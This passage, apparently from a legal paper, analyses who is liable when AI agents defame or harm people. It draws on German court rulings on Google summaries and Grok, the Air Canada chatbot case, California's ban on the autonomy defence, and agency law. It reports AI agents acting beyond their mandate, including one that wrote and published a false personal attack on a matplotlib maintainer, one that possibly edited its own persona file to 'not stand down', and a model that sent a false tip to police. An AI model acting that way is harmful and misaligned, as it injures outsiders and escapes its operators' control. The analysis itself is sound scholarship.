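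In May 2026, Munich's regional court, LG München I (2026), placed Google's AI summaries in the stricter category. A publishing house and a related company had complained about summaries that appeared when someone searched for the publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested. One summary began by confirming that the business was known for dishonest practices, then described subscription traps and advised customers what to do. It cited a law firm's warning that was about other companies and did not mention the publishers.

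The court held that the summaries were Google's own statements because they organised the material under their own headings, answered the question in new words and, more importantly, contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. Google had also introduced the system, and only Google could influence its algorithms. The court rejected the argument that readers could check the links, because the possibility of disproving a statement does not usually excuse the person who makes it. It also pointed out that if Google were not responsible, the companies might have no effective remedy, since they couldn't sue the people who wrote the linked pages for an accusation those people had never made.

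Google has said it will appeal, according to Security Management. The judgment is also narrower than some headlines suggested. The companies wanted an injunction, for which German law requires no proof of fault, and they had complained to Google beforehand. The court therefore left open whether Google had any duty to check a summary before receiving a complaint.

Four days later Berlin's regional court, LG Berlin II (2026), took a different view of the same feature. A perfume company objected to AI texts that named cheap imitations of its scents. The court dismissed the claim, reasoning that Google did not steer the content of the texts and only created the technical conditions for presenting other people's material. But this was a trademark case, in which the company had to show that Google used the marks in its own commercial communication. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) argues that the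 two rulings are compatible, partly because the Berlin texts stayed close to their sources and the Munich summaries did not.

Other lawyers see more of a conflict. The firm Grünecker, in *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), prefers the Berlin approach and warns that attributing every generated answer to the provider would encourage excessive filtering. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, describes the Munich judgment as converging with decisions from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. That may be premature, since he does not discuss Berlin and the Federal Court of Justice has not yet heard the appeal from Hamm. The disagreement matters less for an agent that writes its own essay than it does for search, because even Berlin's reasoning requires third-party material for the machine to present.

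The Hamburg decision is the closest of these to an agent's post. On 6 August 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot, replied to a user on X with a list of German organisations that it said depended heavily on state funding. The list included the campaign group Campact, which denies receiving any public money. LG Hamburg (2025) ordered xAI to stop making the claim. The court held that it made no difference that an AI had written the reply, because xAI operated the account and had made the statements its own by presenting them there.

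The court gave only a few sentences of reasons, in an urgent order without an oral hearing, and xAI had offered no evidence that the claim was true. But the court's reasoning depends on the operation of the account, not on who trained the model. The matplotlib operator ran an agent with other companies' models, so this reasoning is easier to apply to that case than the Munich judgment, which relied partly on Google's influence over its algorithms.

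### The day the post went up

Under these authorities, the claim that the operator published the post when it first appeared would be strongest in Australia. The operator had provided the blog and asked for frequent posts, so on the majority's approach in *Voller* they took part in the publication even if they knew nothing about the attack. One dissenting judge would have held the media companies responsible only for comments with a real connection to the stories they had posted, and the other only for comments that those stories had prompted. Both would probably have agreed that the operator was a publisher, because the operator had asked the agent to write about its work and the attack concerned a piece of that work that Shambaugh had rejected.

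In Germany a court could follow the Hamburg decision and hold that whoever runs an account is responsible for what software posts on it. But the usual test for adopting a statement is whether an average reader would think the defendant had visibly accepted responsibility for it. Readers can see that Grok's account belongs to xAI, whereas the blog carried only the name MJ Rathbun, from which no reader could identify anybody. A court might avoid this problem by treating the operator as someone who caused the infringement directly, since it would be odd if people could escape responsibility by hiding their names.

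The result is less certain in England and the United States, where it would depend on how a court describes the operator's act. The operator's best argument is that a person publishes particular words, and that a connection with the place where they appear is not enough. Section 577 refers to the communication of defamatory matter, and the operator had none to communicate. They opened a blog about software, and a program later wrote something about a stranger that nobody had asked for. If this makes them a publisher, it is hard to see why anyone who provides an outlet and can expect that somebody will eventually misuse it would not be one too. Telephone companies can expect such misuse, and courts do not treat them as publishers of their customers' calls.

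A telephone carrier escapes liability because it transmits another person's speech, and the injured party can sue that person. The comparison is weak here because there is no such person behind the agent's post. This gap, which worried the Munich court, doesn't by itself prove that the operator is the publisher, because the model's developer could fill it instead. But the operator made the publishing decisions by choosing a public blog over private messages, asking for frequent posts and doing without an approval step. A telephone company that set up a caller and commissioned calls from it on a subject of the company's choosing would no longer look much like a carrier.

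On balance, the reply seems the better argument when the agent posted under a standing instruction. It is weaker when the agent chose to post only as a means to some other goal, and weaker still when the operator had forbidden the post and taken sensible steps to enforce the ban. Even if operators lose on publication, they can still dispute fault, including whether they were careless about the truth.

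### Leaving it up

Many of these difficulties disappear once the operator knows about the post. The operator can then read it and decide whether it stays online, so the agent's independence no longer matters very much. The plaintiff has the more familiar task of proving that the defendant knew about the statement, was able to remove it and unreasonably failed to do so.

The classic American example is *Hellar v. Bianco* (1952), in which someone wrote on the wall of a tavern's toilet that a woman was unchaste and added her telephone number. The owner did not remove the writing after hearing about it. The appeal court let the claim go to a jury, according to a later California judgment reproduced by the legal research service Alexi. Volokh also cites a case against General Motors over a factory notice that defamed an employee, but he notes that an Ohio court rejected liability in *Scott v.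 Hull* (1970), another graffiti case. Under the Restatement's comments, owners have a duty to remove defamatory material only when they know it is there, and they need not patrol their property or make inquiries.

A federal statute now protects most websites that leave up posts by other people, but Volokh argues that the older principle should still apply to a person's own posts. He also cites *Cornelius v. Deluca*, a 2010 case in which an Idaho federal court suggested that a defendant could be liable for leaving a post up after learning that its agent had made it. That agent was human, but the suggested liability came from the defendant's own failure to remove the post, so it doesn't obviously depend on what kind of agent made it.

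English law is similar. In *Godfrey v Demon Internet*, which Mr Justice Eady discussed in *Bunt v Tilley*, an internet company lost its statutory defence because it kept a posting on its server after Laurence Godfrey had told it that the posting was defamatory. Eady saw no reason in principle why someone who knowingly permits a defamatory communication, and has an opportunity to prevent it, should escape liability. In *Tamiz v Google* (2013), the Court of Appeal thought it arguable that even Google, as the host of a blogging service, became a publisher of comments if it left them up for too long after a complaint. The claim in *Metropolitan* failed despite a complaint because Google could not simply delete the words. The matplotlib operator, by contrast, could have deleted the post, because the blog was a set of files in an account that they had given the agent.

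American defendants can also argue from the single publication rule that a publisher who did nothing wrong at the start has no duty to take the statement down. Under that rule, which most states follow, a mass publication normally gives rise to one claim, dating from when it first appeared, however long it remains available. Volokh replies on The Volokh Conspiracy that the rule, "properly understood", does not exclude liability for leaving a post up. He would limit that liability to people who can practically remove or correct material after learning that it is probably mistaken. That limit seems fair, and someone who controls a blog would normally fall within it.

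One could still dispute when the operator's knowledge began. The operator's advice to the agent to act more professionally shows that they knew about a quarrel, but not that they had opened the post or knew any of its factual claims were false. A message from Shambaugh identifying the false statements would have settled the matter, but he had no direct way to reach the anonymous owner. The operator must have known about the post by the time they came forward, six days after it appeared.

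What the operator then had to do is also not obvious. Shambaugh asked GitHub to keep the agent's account online as a public record, so the operator could say that it was reasonable to leave the post up. According to Volokh, a publisher who wants to preserve the record can put a prominent correction at the top of the statement, after which reasonable readers will no longer take it as an accusation. The operator could have done that in minutes, without removing any evidence. Taking only partial steps to remove a statement may lead to further dispute. In *Mars, Incorporated v. Lino Gonzalez*, a Texas case, Gonzalez argued that Mars had acted intentionally and unreasonably, in the words of section 577, by deleting a message from individual workstations and changing passwords instead of shutting down its email server. According to a separate opinion, the majority ignored this argument.

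The easier claim covers only the harm done after the defendant knew of the post, and Godfrey limited his claim for damages in this way. Most people read a viral post in its first few days, so much of the damage may be done by the time the agent's owner learns of it. The claim is also of little use for messages that nobody can take back. When the agent Ash emailed an accusation to its whole mailing list, its owner had no page to remove. Someone accused this way would have to rely on what the owner did before the email went out.

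## Does the agent's own choice break the chain of causation?

An owner who faces a claim over what they did before a message went out can reply that the agent took the harmful step later and on its own. In the matplotlib case, the operator set up a blog and asked for frequent posts, and the agent then researched Scott Shambaugh and wrote an attack on him. The operator could admit to starting all this and still argue that the agent's choice came between the instruction and the harm. "Choice" here means only that no person selected the step, so the argument doesn't require the software to have a mind.

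### One post with many causes

The but-for test rules out few possible causes, since the post depended on the operator's order to blog, the agent software and the GitHub account. Even Shambaugh's own action meets the test, because the agent wrote about him only after he closed its request, but nobody thinks this makes him responsible for the attack.

A harm can also have more than one legal cause. If two careless drivers collide and injure a cyclist, the cyclist can usually claim against both. The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an analysis for members voting on an AI liability bill, gives the example of a company whose navigation software causes a crash. The company isn't cleared just because the carmaker was also at fault for leaving out a manual override. Similarly, naming the model's developer as another cause of the post won't help the operator, who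 needs to show that something later displaced their own part in causing it.

### When a later act takes over

Lawyers call an event that breaks the chain of causation a superseding cause. Suppose a house-sitter goes out and leaves the front door open, and a thief steals the silver. The theft is someone else's deliberate crime, but it doesn't excuse the house-sitter, because people shut their doors to keep thieves out. Now suppose a passing cyclist turns to look at the open door and rides into a lamp post. The open door is a but-for cause of that injury too, but the house-sitter isn't responsible for it, because people don't shut their doors to keep cyclists from being distracted.

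Section 449 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* states the rule behind the first example. A later act, even a crime, does not relieve the earlier actor of liability if the likelihood of that act is what made the earlier conduct careless. The *Restatement (Third)* reaches much the same result through the scope-of-risk test. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) summarises section 29 as limiting liability to harms that fall within the risks that made the defendant's conduct wrongful. Section 34 applies the same limit when another act intervenes. A court must therefore identify what was careless about the defendant's conduct before deciding whether a later act breaks the chain.

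Courts have the most experience with intervening acts by people. In *LeBouef v. Goodyear* (1980), a federal appeals court held a tyre maker liable for a high-speed crash, even though the tyres were rated only for 85 miles an hour, because the company could foresee that someone would fit them to a sports car and drive faster. A person's deliberate wrong is still the most likely kind of act to break the chain, presumably in part because the victim can sue the wrongdoer instead. Mukherjee and Chang accept, for example, that a user who intentionally gets round a developer's robust safeguards may put the harm outside the developer's liability.

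An animal also acts without orders, but the law treats it as property, and the victim sues its owner or keeper. If someone leaves a gate open and their dog bites the postman, no court would ask whether the dog's decision relieved the owner of liability, though it might well ask what the owner knew about the dog. Under section 509 of the *Restatement (Second)*, the keeper of a domestic animal is strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of carelessness, if they know or have reason to know that it is abnormally dangerous. Like a dog, an agent can't be sued. But its owner can learn part of its temperament by reading a text file, instead of having to infer it all from past behaviour as a dog's owner does.

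Responsibility for what machines do has generally fallen on a person or a company, though not always the one with the most control. In October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. The robotaxi's sensors had tracked the pedestrian, but its software misclassified the impact as a side-on collision, and the car dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet as it began to pull over. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to correct the software, and Mukherjee and Chang treat the manoeuvre as a defect in the company's design. By contrast, after a fatal crash involving an Uber test vehicle in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver and not the company.

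Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could apply for a bereavement fare after booking at full price. The airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt $812.02, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025).

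A natural event such as a lightning strike can break the chain of causation, just as a person's act can, even though it leaves no one else to sue. The lack of another defendant therefore doesn't prove that the operator legally caused the attack on Shambaugh. A court would still have to decide whether such an attack was among the risks that made the operator's conduct careless.

### How much did anyone have to foresee?

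The answer depends heavily on how specifically one describes the attack. If liability required foreseeing a 1,100-word essay that accused a matplotlib maintainer of prejudice because he had closed a request to make the library faster, nobody would ever be liable for an agent's post, because no one could predict such details. But every owner would be liable if it were enough to foresee "something harmful". A more useful description falls between these. For example, an owner might foresee that an agent with orders not to back down could attack a person who stands in the way of its task, or that an agent that posts without review could publish something false about a real person.

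Yao reports legal scholar Anat Lior's proposal that courts should judge foreseeability at a fairly general level. Alignment failures, in which an AI system does something other than what people wanted, are foreseeable as a class even if nobody can predict a particular one. Yao takes the proposal seriously but objects that it establishes only that somebody owed a duty of care. The operator and the developer could both foresee the class, so foreseeability doesn't help divide fault between them. The class is also very wide, since it includes both booking the wrong hotel and accusing a stranger of fraud.

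The scope-of-risk test offers a less arbitrary way to choose a description. The plaintiff has to specify what the defendant did carelessly, and this allegation largely determines which risks count. If the defendant carelessly let an agent post without review, the risk is that an unread post will defame somebody, which covers a false statement about Shambaugh. If the defendant carelessly gave the agent combative instructions, the risk is narrower, but it still covers an attack on someone who rejects the agent's work.

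Other careless acts would not lead to liability for the post. If an operator forgets to set a spending limit, and the agent spends the operator's money on a web address and publishes a libel there, the missing limit is a but-for cause of the libel. But people set spending limits to protect their money, so the libel is outside the risk that made the omission careless.

The California Legislature's analysis reasons similarly about its imaginary navigation software. The company skips recommended safety tests, and a car using the software meets an unmarked road closure, speeds up and hits a pedestrian. The analysis treats the accident as foreseeable because road closures are common, and it doesn't ask whether anyone could have predicted that particular closure. The same reasoning could apply to the false murder tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic's instructions did not rule out submitting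 forms on random web pages, so there was an obvious risk that the model would send invented information to whoever received the form. Under that reasoning, nobody had to foresee that the recipient would be the police.

An operator could complain that this lets plaintiffs win by careful drafting, because every false post becomes foreseeable once they allege a failure to review posts. But the operator can also argue that skipping review was not careless, and if the court agrees, it never reaches causation. Under a formula that Judge Learned Hand gave in 1947, conduct is careless if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss, or *B* < *PL*. Reading a blog post takes a few minutes, so *B* looks small, although someone who runs an agent to avoid such work would put it higher. The operator would say that *P* is small too, because posts about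 software seldom defame anyone. Much of the argument over what an operator could foresee is therefore about whether they took reasonable care.

### Does autonomy weaken the link?

*Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) is more pessimistic about tracing responsibility. It argues that courts normally rely on how much the user controlled the output or how well the maker could foresee it, and that one of these is generally enough. If someone uses ChatGPT to draft a contract and the contract contains errors, the user had control of the document and will probably bear the loss. A company that sells a diagnostic tool with one narrow purpose can anticipate what may go wrong.

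They argue that both become unreliable with an agent. Its behaviour is stochastic (the same instruction can lead to different series of actions), dynamic (it depends on earlier exchanges) and adaptive (it changes with the user's feedback). They call this combination "fluid agency". The user no longer chooses the steps, and the maker can no longer count on a fixed use. One of their examples is a tool for drafting contracts that gradually starts making financial forecasts.

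They also argue that people's contributions and the agent's become too entangled to separate reliably. They think logs do not solve this problem, because logs record inputs and outputs but not where an idea originated. They fear that nobody will then fit the legal description of a responsible party, or that blame will fall on the nearest human, however little control that person had. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls the second outcome a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

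They propose that the law stop searching for origins when reasonable record-keeping cannot reveal them, and instead place responsibility on whoever was best able to manage the risk beforehand. Where serious harm is possible, this might mean strict liability for developers and broader liability for organisations that deploy AI, with a reduction for those that tested and monitored it properly. For smaller and more common harms, they suggest no-fault compensation modelled on the US scheme for vaccine injuries.

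This is a persuasive description of agents, but the legal conclusion seems too strong. Origins matter in copyright and patent law, which the article also covers, because copyright depends on who created the expression in a work and a patent on who conceived the invention. Negligence depends instead on who took a careless step and whether the harm was among the risks of that step. A court can find, without knowing which earlier exchange led to the attack, that the operator gave an agent a public blog without any review of its posts.

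*Operational Agency*, also by Mukherjee and Chang, develops a less radical answer, which uses evidence about an AI system in place of direct evidence about people's states of mind. The system's goals are evidence of what its makers intended, its ability to predict outcomes is evidence of what they could foresee, and its safeguards are evidence of how much care they took. The paper then links the people, companies and agents involved in a graph and weights each link as heavy, moderate or light according to how much it mattered to the harm.

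In their main example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent launches further agents that copy protected material. The developer had ranked speed above legal compliance and had predicted the copying from its own tests, and the agent's log contained a warning about infringement just before it went ahead. They argue that the copying does not break the chain on these facts, because it is "the very materialization of the risk the developer created". The user's causal link is weak if the request was innocent, but strong if the user told the agent to bypass a competitor's access restrictions. Such a prompt could supersede the developer's carelessness, though the developer might still share liability for supplying such an easily exploited tool.

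The reply fits the Restatement rule, but the example relies on very favourable evidence. An agent's act counts as the developer's own risk come true only if the plaintiff proves that this risk made the design careless. The paper accepts this, stating that its framework is not strict liability and would find no fault where the behaviour was truly unforeseeable and weak safeguards did not enable it.

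They are less careful about what a developer should be able to foresee. They argue that a developer cannot claim ignorance of risks that appear in its training data. But a model trained on much of the internet has processed descriptions of almost every wrong people commit, so the argument, taken literally, would make nearly everything foreseeable and bring back most of the strict liability they disclaim. A logged warning about a particular action is much better evidence of what the developer could foresee.

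### Who wrote "Don't stand down"?

The matplotlib agent's persona file contains the line "Don't stand down", and it is unclear whether the operator or the agent added it. If the operator did, both theories reach much the same result. On the *Operational Agency* graph, the link from the operator to the agent would probably be heavy, because the operator had set a goal of standing firm and had no review of posts to offset it. Even under *Fluid Agency*, this is a relatively easy case, because a human instruction is visibly connected to what happened.

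The operator's best answer would be that telling an agent to stand firm is different from telling it to lie. A person may reasonably want an agent that defends its code, and libel requires a false statement. However, an instruction to keep arguing is likely to produce more text about the opponent, and language models often make up details. False claims about a maintainer therefore seem close enough to the risk that the instruction created.

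If the agent added the line itself, perhaps after reading posts on Moltbook, the operator could argue that the edit was a superseding cause. This would succeed only if the risk of such edits was not part of why it was careless to let the agent change the file. That is hard to show, because the file contained an invitation for the agent to revise it, and the agent was reading material from strangers. OpenClaw's template contains the same invitation, so a similar argument would apply to the software maker.

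The file also included an instruction for the agent to report any change. An operator who ignored such a report would have a weak defence. If the agent made the edit without reporting it, the operator is less closely connected to the attack, although they could have opened the file at any time. Under the *Fluid Agency* approach, a court that could not establish who wrote the line would instead look for the party best able to control the risk. That would probably be the operator, who could have locked the file. But ordinary negligence law leads to the same result without a new principle.

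Yao gives more weight to the agent's independence. He divides the incident into stages and suggests that the interaction moved towards "autonomous drift" when the agent turned a rejection into a personal attack. In a full case of drift, he would release the user from liability for what the agent did. To decide whether a case qualifies, he asks whether a logged series of steps connects the user's aim to the harmful act through ordinary means-end reasoning. The matplotlib record arguably shows such a connection. The operator wanted code contributions and blog posts about them, a maintainer rejected a contribution, and the agent blogged about the rejection and linked to the post in the discussion of its code.

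All this assumes that the line made a difference, which isn't certain. A model's output varies from run to run, so the same agent might have attacked Shambaugh without the line. One could in principle run the agent many times with and without the line and compare the results. Suppose it produced an attack in 30 of 1,000 runs with the line and 10 of 1,000 without. About two-thirds of the attacks in the first group, (30 − 10)/30, would be due to the line. That would be enough to conclude that the line more likely than not caused the attack on Shambaugh. If the runs with the line produced only 15 attacks and the other runs still produced 10, the share would be a third, and the plaintiff would need to rely on another careless act, such as the lack of review.

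*Operational Agency* leaves the factual side of causation to other rules. In *Fluid Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang recommend research that would give courts statistical evidence of how much of an output came from human prompts, noting that courts already accept statistics in discrimination and antitrust cases. Such research would be hard to do on the matplotlib agent because its operator switched between several models.

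### California's ban on the autonomy defence

Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not assert that the system "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". Assembly Bill 316, which added the section, passed its final Assembly vote by 78 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025). It took effect on 1 January 2026, about six weeks before the attack on Shambaugh. The definition of AI includes systems with varying levels of autonomy whose outputs can influence physical or virtual environments, so it clearly covers an agent that posts online.

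Under the section, a defendant may still raise any other affirmative defence, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and may present evidence of the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". An operator and a developer can therefore each argue that the other was partly to blame.

These protections were not in the bill that the California Senate Judiciary Committee considered in June 2025. TechNet, a network of technology executives, and the California Chamber of Commerce warned that courts might read that version as excluding any evidence about an AI system's behaviour. The committee replied in its analysis that plaintiffs would still have to prove every element of their claims and that defendants could present evidence in rebuttal. The Senate added the protections on 2 September to clarify the matter, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *AB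 316* (2025). The final analysis for the Assembly still records TechNet's objection that the bill would create strict liability, but that reading is hard to defend now that the protections are in place.

The line between the forbidden argument and the permitted ones is harder to draw. The operator can't argue that they are not liable because the agent acted on its own, but they can argue that no reasonable person would have expected an agent that blogs about software to defame a maintainer. Under the scope-of-risk test, a claim that the agent's act was a superseding cause is mostly an argument that the harm was unforeseeable, so the law bars less than it appears to.

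The prohibition rules out Air Canada's position that software is responsible for itself, and the argument that an agent's independence is enough to break the chain of causation, as a person's deliberate wrong sometimes is. A defendant probably can't ask a jury to assign a percentage of the fault to the agent either, since that would be the autonomy defence in another form, although the word "entity" leaves some room for dispute. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", which seems about right. According to the California Legislature's analysis, the bill ensures that AI outputs are "legally tied to developers or users", but the text does not go that far. Even in the analysis's own example, the injured pedestrian has to prove flaws in the software's design or testing.

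In a California negligence claim, the plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed and breached a duty of care, that the breach was both the actual and the proximate cause of the injury, and that damage resulted. The analysis lists defamation among the negligence-based claims, but this is only partly right because public figures have to prove actual malice. Someone suing in California over a post like the one about Shambaugh would still have to prove the elements of defamation: a false statement of fact, publication by the defendant, fault and harm. They would also have to show that the defendant's act or omission was a but-for cause or a substantial factor, and that the harm was among the risks that made that act or omission wrongful.

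No published decision appears to have applied the section yet, but it is less than a year old and many trial-court rulings go unreported. The California Senate Judiciary Committee had no example of a defendant successfully using the autonomy defence, which the section forbids, and the California Legislature's analysis describes that defence as untested. According to the analysis, companies facing claims over AI have relied on free speech, on the federal immunity for online services, or on the plaintiff's failure to prove negligence or strict liability. Those arguments remain available in California, and in most other states a defendant could also still try the autonomy defence.

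## Is an AI agent an agent in the legal sense?

An operator who can't rely on the software's independence alone might turn to agency law, which governs what happens when one person acts for another. Employers sometimes escape liability when an employee abandons the job, and customers usually aren't liable for an independent contractor's methods. The operator could argue that an AI agent resembles an employee or a contractor, so the same rules should apply.

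### Consent, control and authority

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* is the main American summary of agency law. Under section 1.01, reproduced in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), agency arises when one person, the principal, shows that they want another person, the agent, to act on their behalf and under their control, and the agent agrees. For example, if a shop owner asks someone to order stock and that person agrees, the contract they sign with a supplier binds the owner.

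How far this power extends depends on the agent's authority. An agent has actual authority for an act if they reasonably believe, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it done. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, imagine a boss who tells an assistant at 3 p.m. to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant pays FedEx $150, although UPS would have charged $100 and the postal service $75. The assistant probably had authority to choose FedEx, because the order was urgent and left the method open. A principal who grants wide discretion is bound by the agent's reasonable use of it, even if the principal later regrets granting it.

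The operator in the matplotlib case gave the agent, MJ Rathbun, very wide discretion with messages such as "respond how you want". If MJ Rathbun had been a human assistant, a court would ask whether a reasonable assistant could have thought that the operator wanted a personal attack on a maintainer. The line "Everything else is fair game" in the persona file suggests so, but the stated aim of contributing to scientific software suggests otherwise. This test is awkward to apply to a program because it depends on what the agent believed.

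A more basic problem is that software can't agree to act for anyone, as Desai and Riedl point out. The usual penalties for a disloyal agent, such as losing pay or owing damages, don't discipline software either, since a program has no pay to lose. Kolt (2026) similarly doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on systems that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. Both articles still use agency law to identify what can go wrong when people delegate, such as when a delegate knows more than the principal or serves someone else's interests. Using agency law this way doesn't require treating the software as a legal agent.

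### A program as an instrument

According to Powell's *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, comment e to section 1.04 of the Restatement describes a computer program as "not capable of acting as a principal or an agent" and treats programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". A principal or agent must be a person, meaning someone or something that can hold legal rights and owe legal duties. The law gives companies that capacity but not animals, however independent they are. The Restatement's notes cite a case in which a court treated a dog as the dangerous weapon in an armed robbery.

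Seng and Tan (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Agents*, use the term "instrumentality principle" for the rule that what a person does through an instrument is the person's own act. They contrast a computer with a child who shops online with a parent's permission. The child can be the parent's legal agent because she is a person and understands enough to consent, but the computer she uses is nobody's agent.

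On this view, Scott Shambaugh would argue that the operator published the post, using the MJ Rathbun software as a tool. He would not have to show that the software itself committed a libel for which the operator is liable, so he would avoid the difficulty of treating the operator as the helper of a wrongdoer that doesn't legally exist. The operator also could not rely on an employer's usual defenses, because those limit liability for another person's acts and here there is no other person.

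But the principle doesn't establish that the user acted intentionally or carelessly. The operator didn't choose the words of the post the way someone hammering a nail chooses each blow. If a court treated every output as the user's deliberate statement, even the dentist whose blocking hook failed because of a hidden defect would be liable, which section 577 of the torts Restatement doesn't support.

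It may also be unclear who was using the software. When an impostor told the agent Ash to email an accusation to all its contacts, the impostor was arguably the user, much as a stranger who picks up an unlocked phone is the one sending the messages they type. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) also describes the developer as a "third person in the room", because the developer's safeguards and background instructions affect what the agent does. The distinction between developer and user makes little difference in the Philadelphia case, since Anthropic was both.

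Powell thinks the Restatement's position is out of date. It is qualified by the words "at present", and he argues that it was written with simple, rule-following programs in mind, not systems that can cope with unexpected events. He would recognise autonomous systems as persons under agency law, either directly or through a company they control. An article in Communications of the ACM also favours treating sophisticated programs as legal agents, because existing rules on principals and agents would then protect both users and the people who deal with the programs. Vladeck (2014), in *Machines Without Principals*, is more hesitant. He finds it hard to think of a machine as anything but a person's agent, but says the concept may no longer work for fully autonomous machines.

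The Restatement's position seems stronger than Powell allows, because its test is legal capacity, and a model doesn't acquire rights and duties by getting better at planning. Giving a model legal personality would also do little for someone in Shambaugh's position, because the model would have no money to pay damages. In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan observes that companies, Hindu idols and rivers with legal personality have all acted through human officeholders, who can be questioned, prosecuted and replaced. An AI agent may have nobody in that role. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) conclude that the law can attribute an AI system's conduct to people, and even treat it as intentional for some purposes, without making the system a person.

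### An airline's chatbot

The best-known ruling on a firm's responsibility for its software's statements is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother died in November 2022, asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that customers could apply for the reduced rate after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page that gave the opposite rule. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two flights and applied for the reduction, which the airline refused.

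The tribunal found that Air Canada had negligently misrepresented its policy. The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on its answer. The tribunal held that customers don't have to check one part of a website against another. It awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal said this amounted to claiming that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity", a phrase often misattributed to the airline. It held that the chatbot was "just a part of Air Canada's website" and that the airline was responsible for all the information on the site. This is close to the instrumentality principle, although the tribunal didn't use the term.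 The airline's argument would probably have failed under agency law too, since a firm is ordinarily responsible for what its staff tell customers in the course of their work.

Sookman (2024) calls *Moffatt v. Air Canada* an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Hedley (2024), a law academic writing to colleagues a few days after the ruling, called it "a low-level decision" that analysed the problem rather superficially. That criticism seems fair because Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and Air Canada gave no evidence about how the chatbot worked. The duty of care also arose from a commercial relationship, which Shambaugh and the matplotlib operator never had. The decision is good support for treating a company's software as part of the company, but much weaker support for a stranger's claim against an anonymous person whose agent wrote about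 him.

Later rulings have not settled the point. In 2025, the Hamburg court reached a similar result over Grok's false claim about the campaign group Campact, but it relied on xAI's operation of the account rather than on agency law. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal court in California allowed a rejected job applicant to argue that Workday, whose software screens candidates, was the agent of the employers who used the software. The alleged agent was the company, which can consent to act for others and can be sued. No decision yet seems to treat an AI agent's unprompted post as the act of a legal agent.

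### If the agent were an employee

A court could still apply the rules on employees by analogy. Under section 7.07 of the agency Restatement, an employer is vicariously liable for wrongs that an employee commits within the scope of employment. That scope includes assigned work and conduct subject to the employer's control, but not anything the employee does independently without meaning to further the employer's interests.

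If a delivery driver hits a cyclist while carrying parcels, the employer is liable. The employer will probably still be liable if the driver had gone two streets out of the way to buy a coffee, which lawyers call a detour. If the driver had taken the van to the seaside for the weekend, the employer would not be vicariously liable. Lawyers call such a trip a frolic, a term that dates from an English judgment of 1834. The driver would be liable in all three cases.

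An independent contractor differs from an employee because the customer orders a result and leaves the methods to the contractor. As Yao explains, the customer is then generally not liable for wrongs the contractor commits in choosing those methods. Under the Restatement, a worker is an employee if the principal controls, or has the right to control, the "manner and means" of the work, even if the work is unpaid.

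A principal can also be liable for an act they never authorised if the agent appeared to have authority. An outsider must reasonably believe that the agent may act for the principal, and that belief must be traceable to something the principal said or did. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* gives the example of a bar manager who tells a drinks distributor that she is authorised to make agreements for new products. Under the Restatement, her word alone should not be enough, but the owner's decision to make her manager might be.

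Section 7.08 of the Restatement extends this idea to wrongs, including defamation, that an agent commits while dealing or communicating with others under apparent authority. For instance, a company's press officer might send reporters a false accusation against a competitor after the director has forbidden any comment. The company may be liable because the reporters don't know about the ban and have good reason to think the press officer speaks for the company.

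If courts applied this rule to software, it would matter most when an agent posts from an account in a known owner's name. A dentist's private instruction never to discuss patients would not necessarily protect the practice if its agent accused a patient of not paying her bills, because readers would reasonably take the reply as the practice's own. The rule would help Shambaugh much less, because MJ Rathbun's blog named no principal and readers had no reason to think it spoke for any particular person. A victim might therefore have a stronger case against a business that openly uses an agent than against someone who runs one anonymously.

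### Yao's argument that drift is a frolic

Yao makes the most developed attempt to apply these rules to AI agents. He argues that people and agents divide up plans in ways that resemble arrangements already recognized in law, though he doesn't claim that software is a human colleague. He also argues that a detailed log can show where the division failed. He distinguishes three kinds of interaction.

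In pure tool use, a person controls each step, as with a calculator or a text editor, and the ordinary rules on defective products apply. In collaborative planning, the person and the system each contribute part of the plan. Usually the person sets a goal and the agent chooses the means, though it can be the other way round, as when lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* filed a brief containing cases that ChatGPT had invented. In autonomous drift, the agent changes its intermediate goals or takes steps without checking with the user. Yao's main example is a companion chatbot that gradually starts to encourage self-harm without being asked to.

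To classify a harmful step, a court would put four questions to the log:

1. Had a person set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step, as means to an end?
3. Was the step within the agent's declared capabilities and the permissions it had received?
4. Did the step cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation, for example because it was irreversible or affected an outsider?

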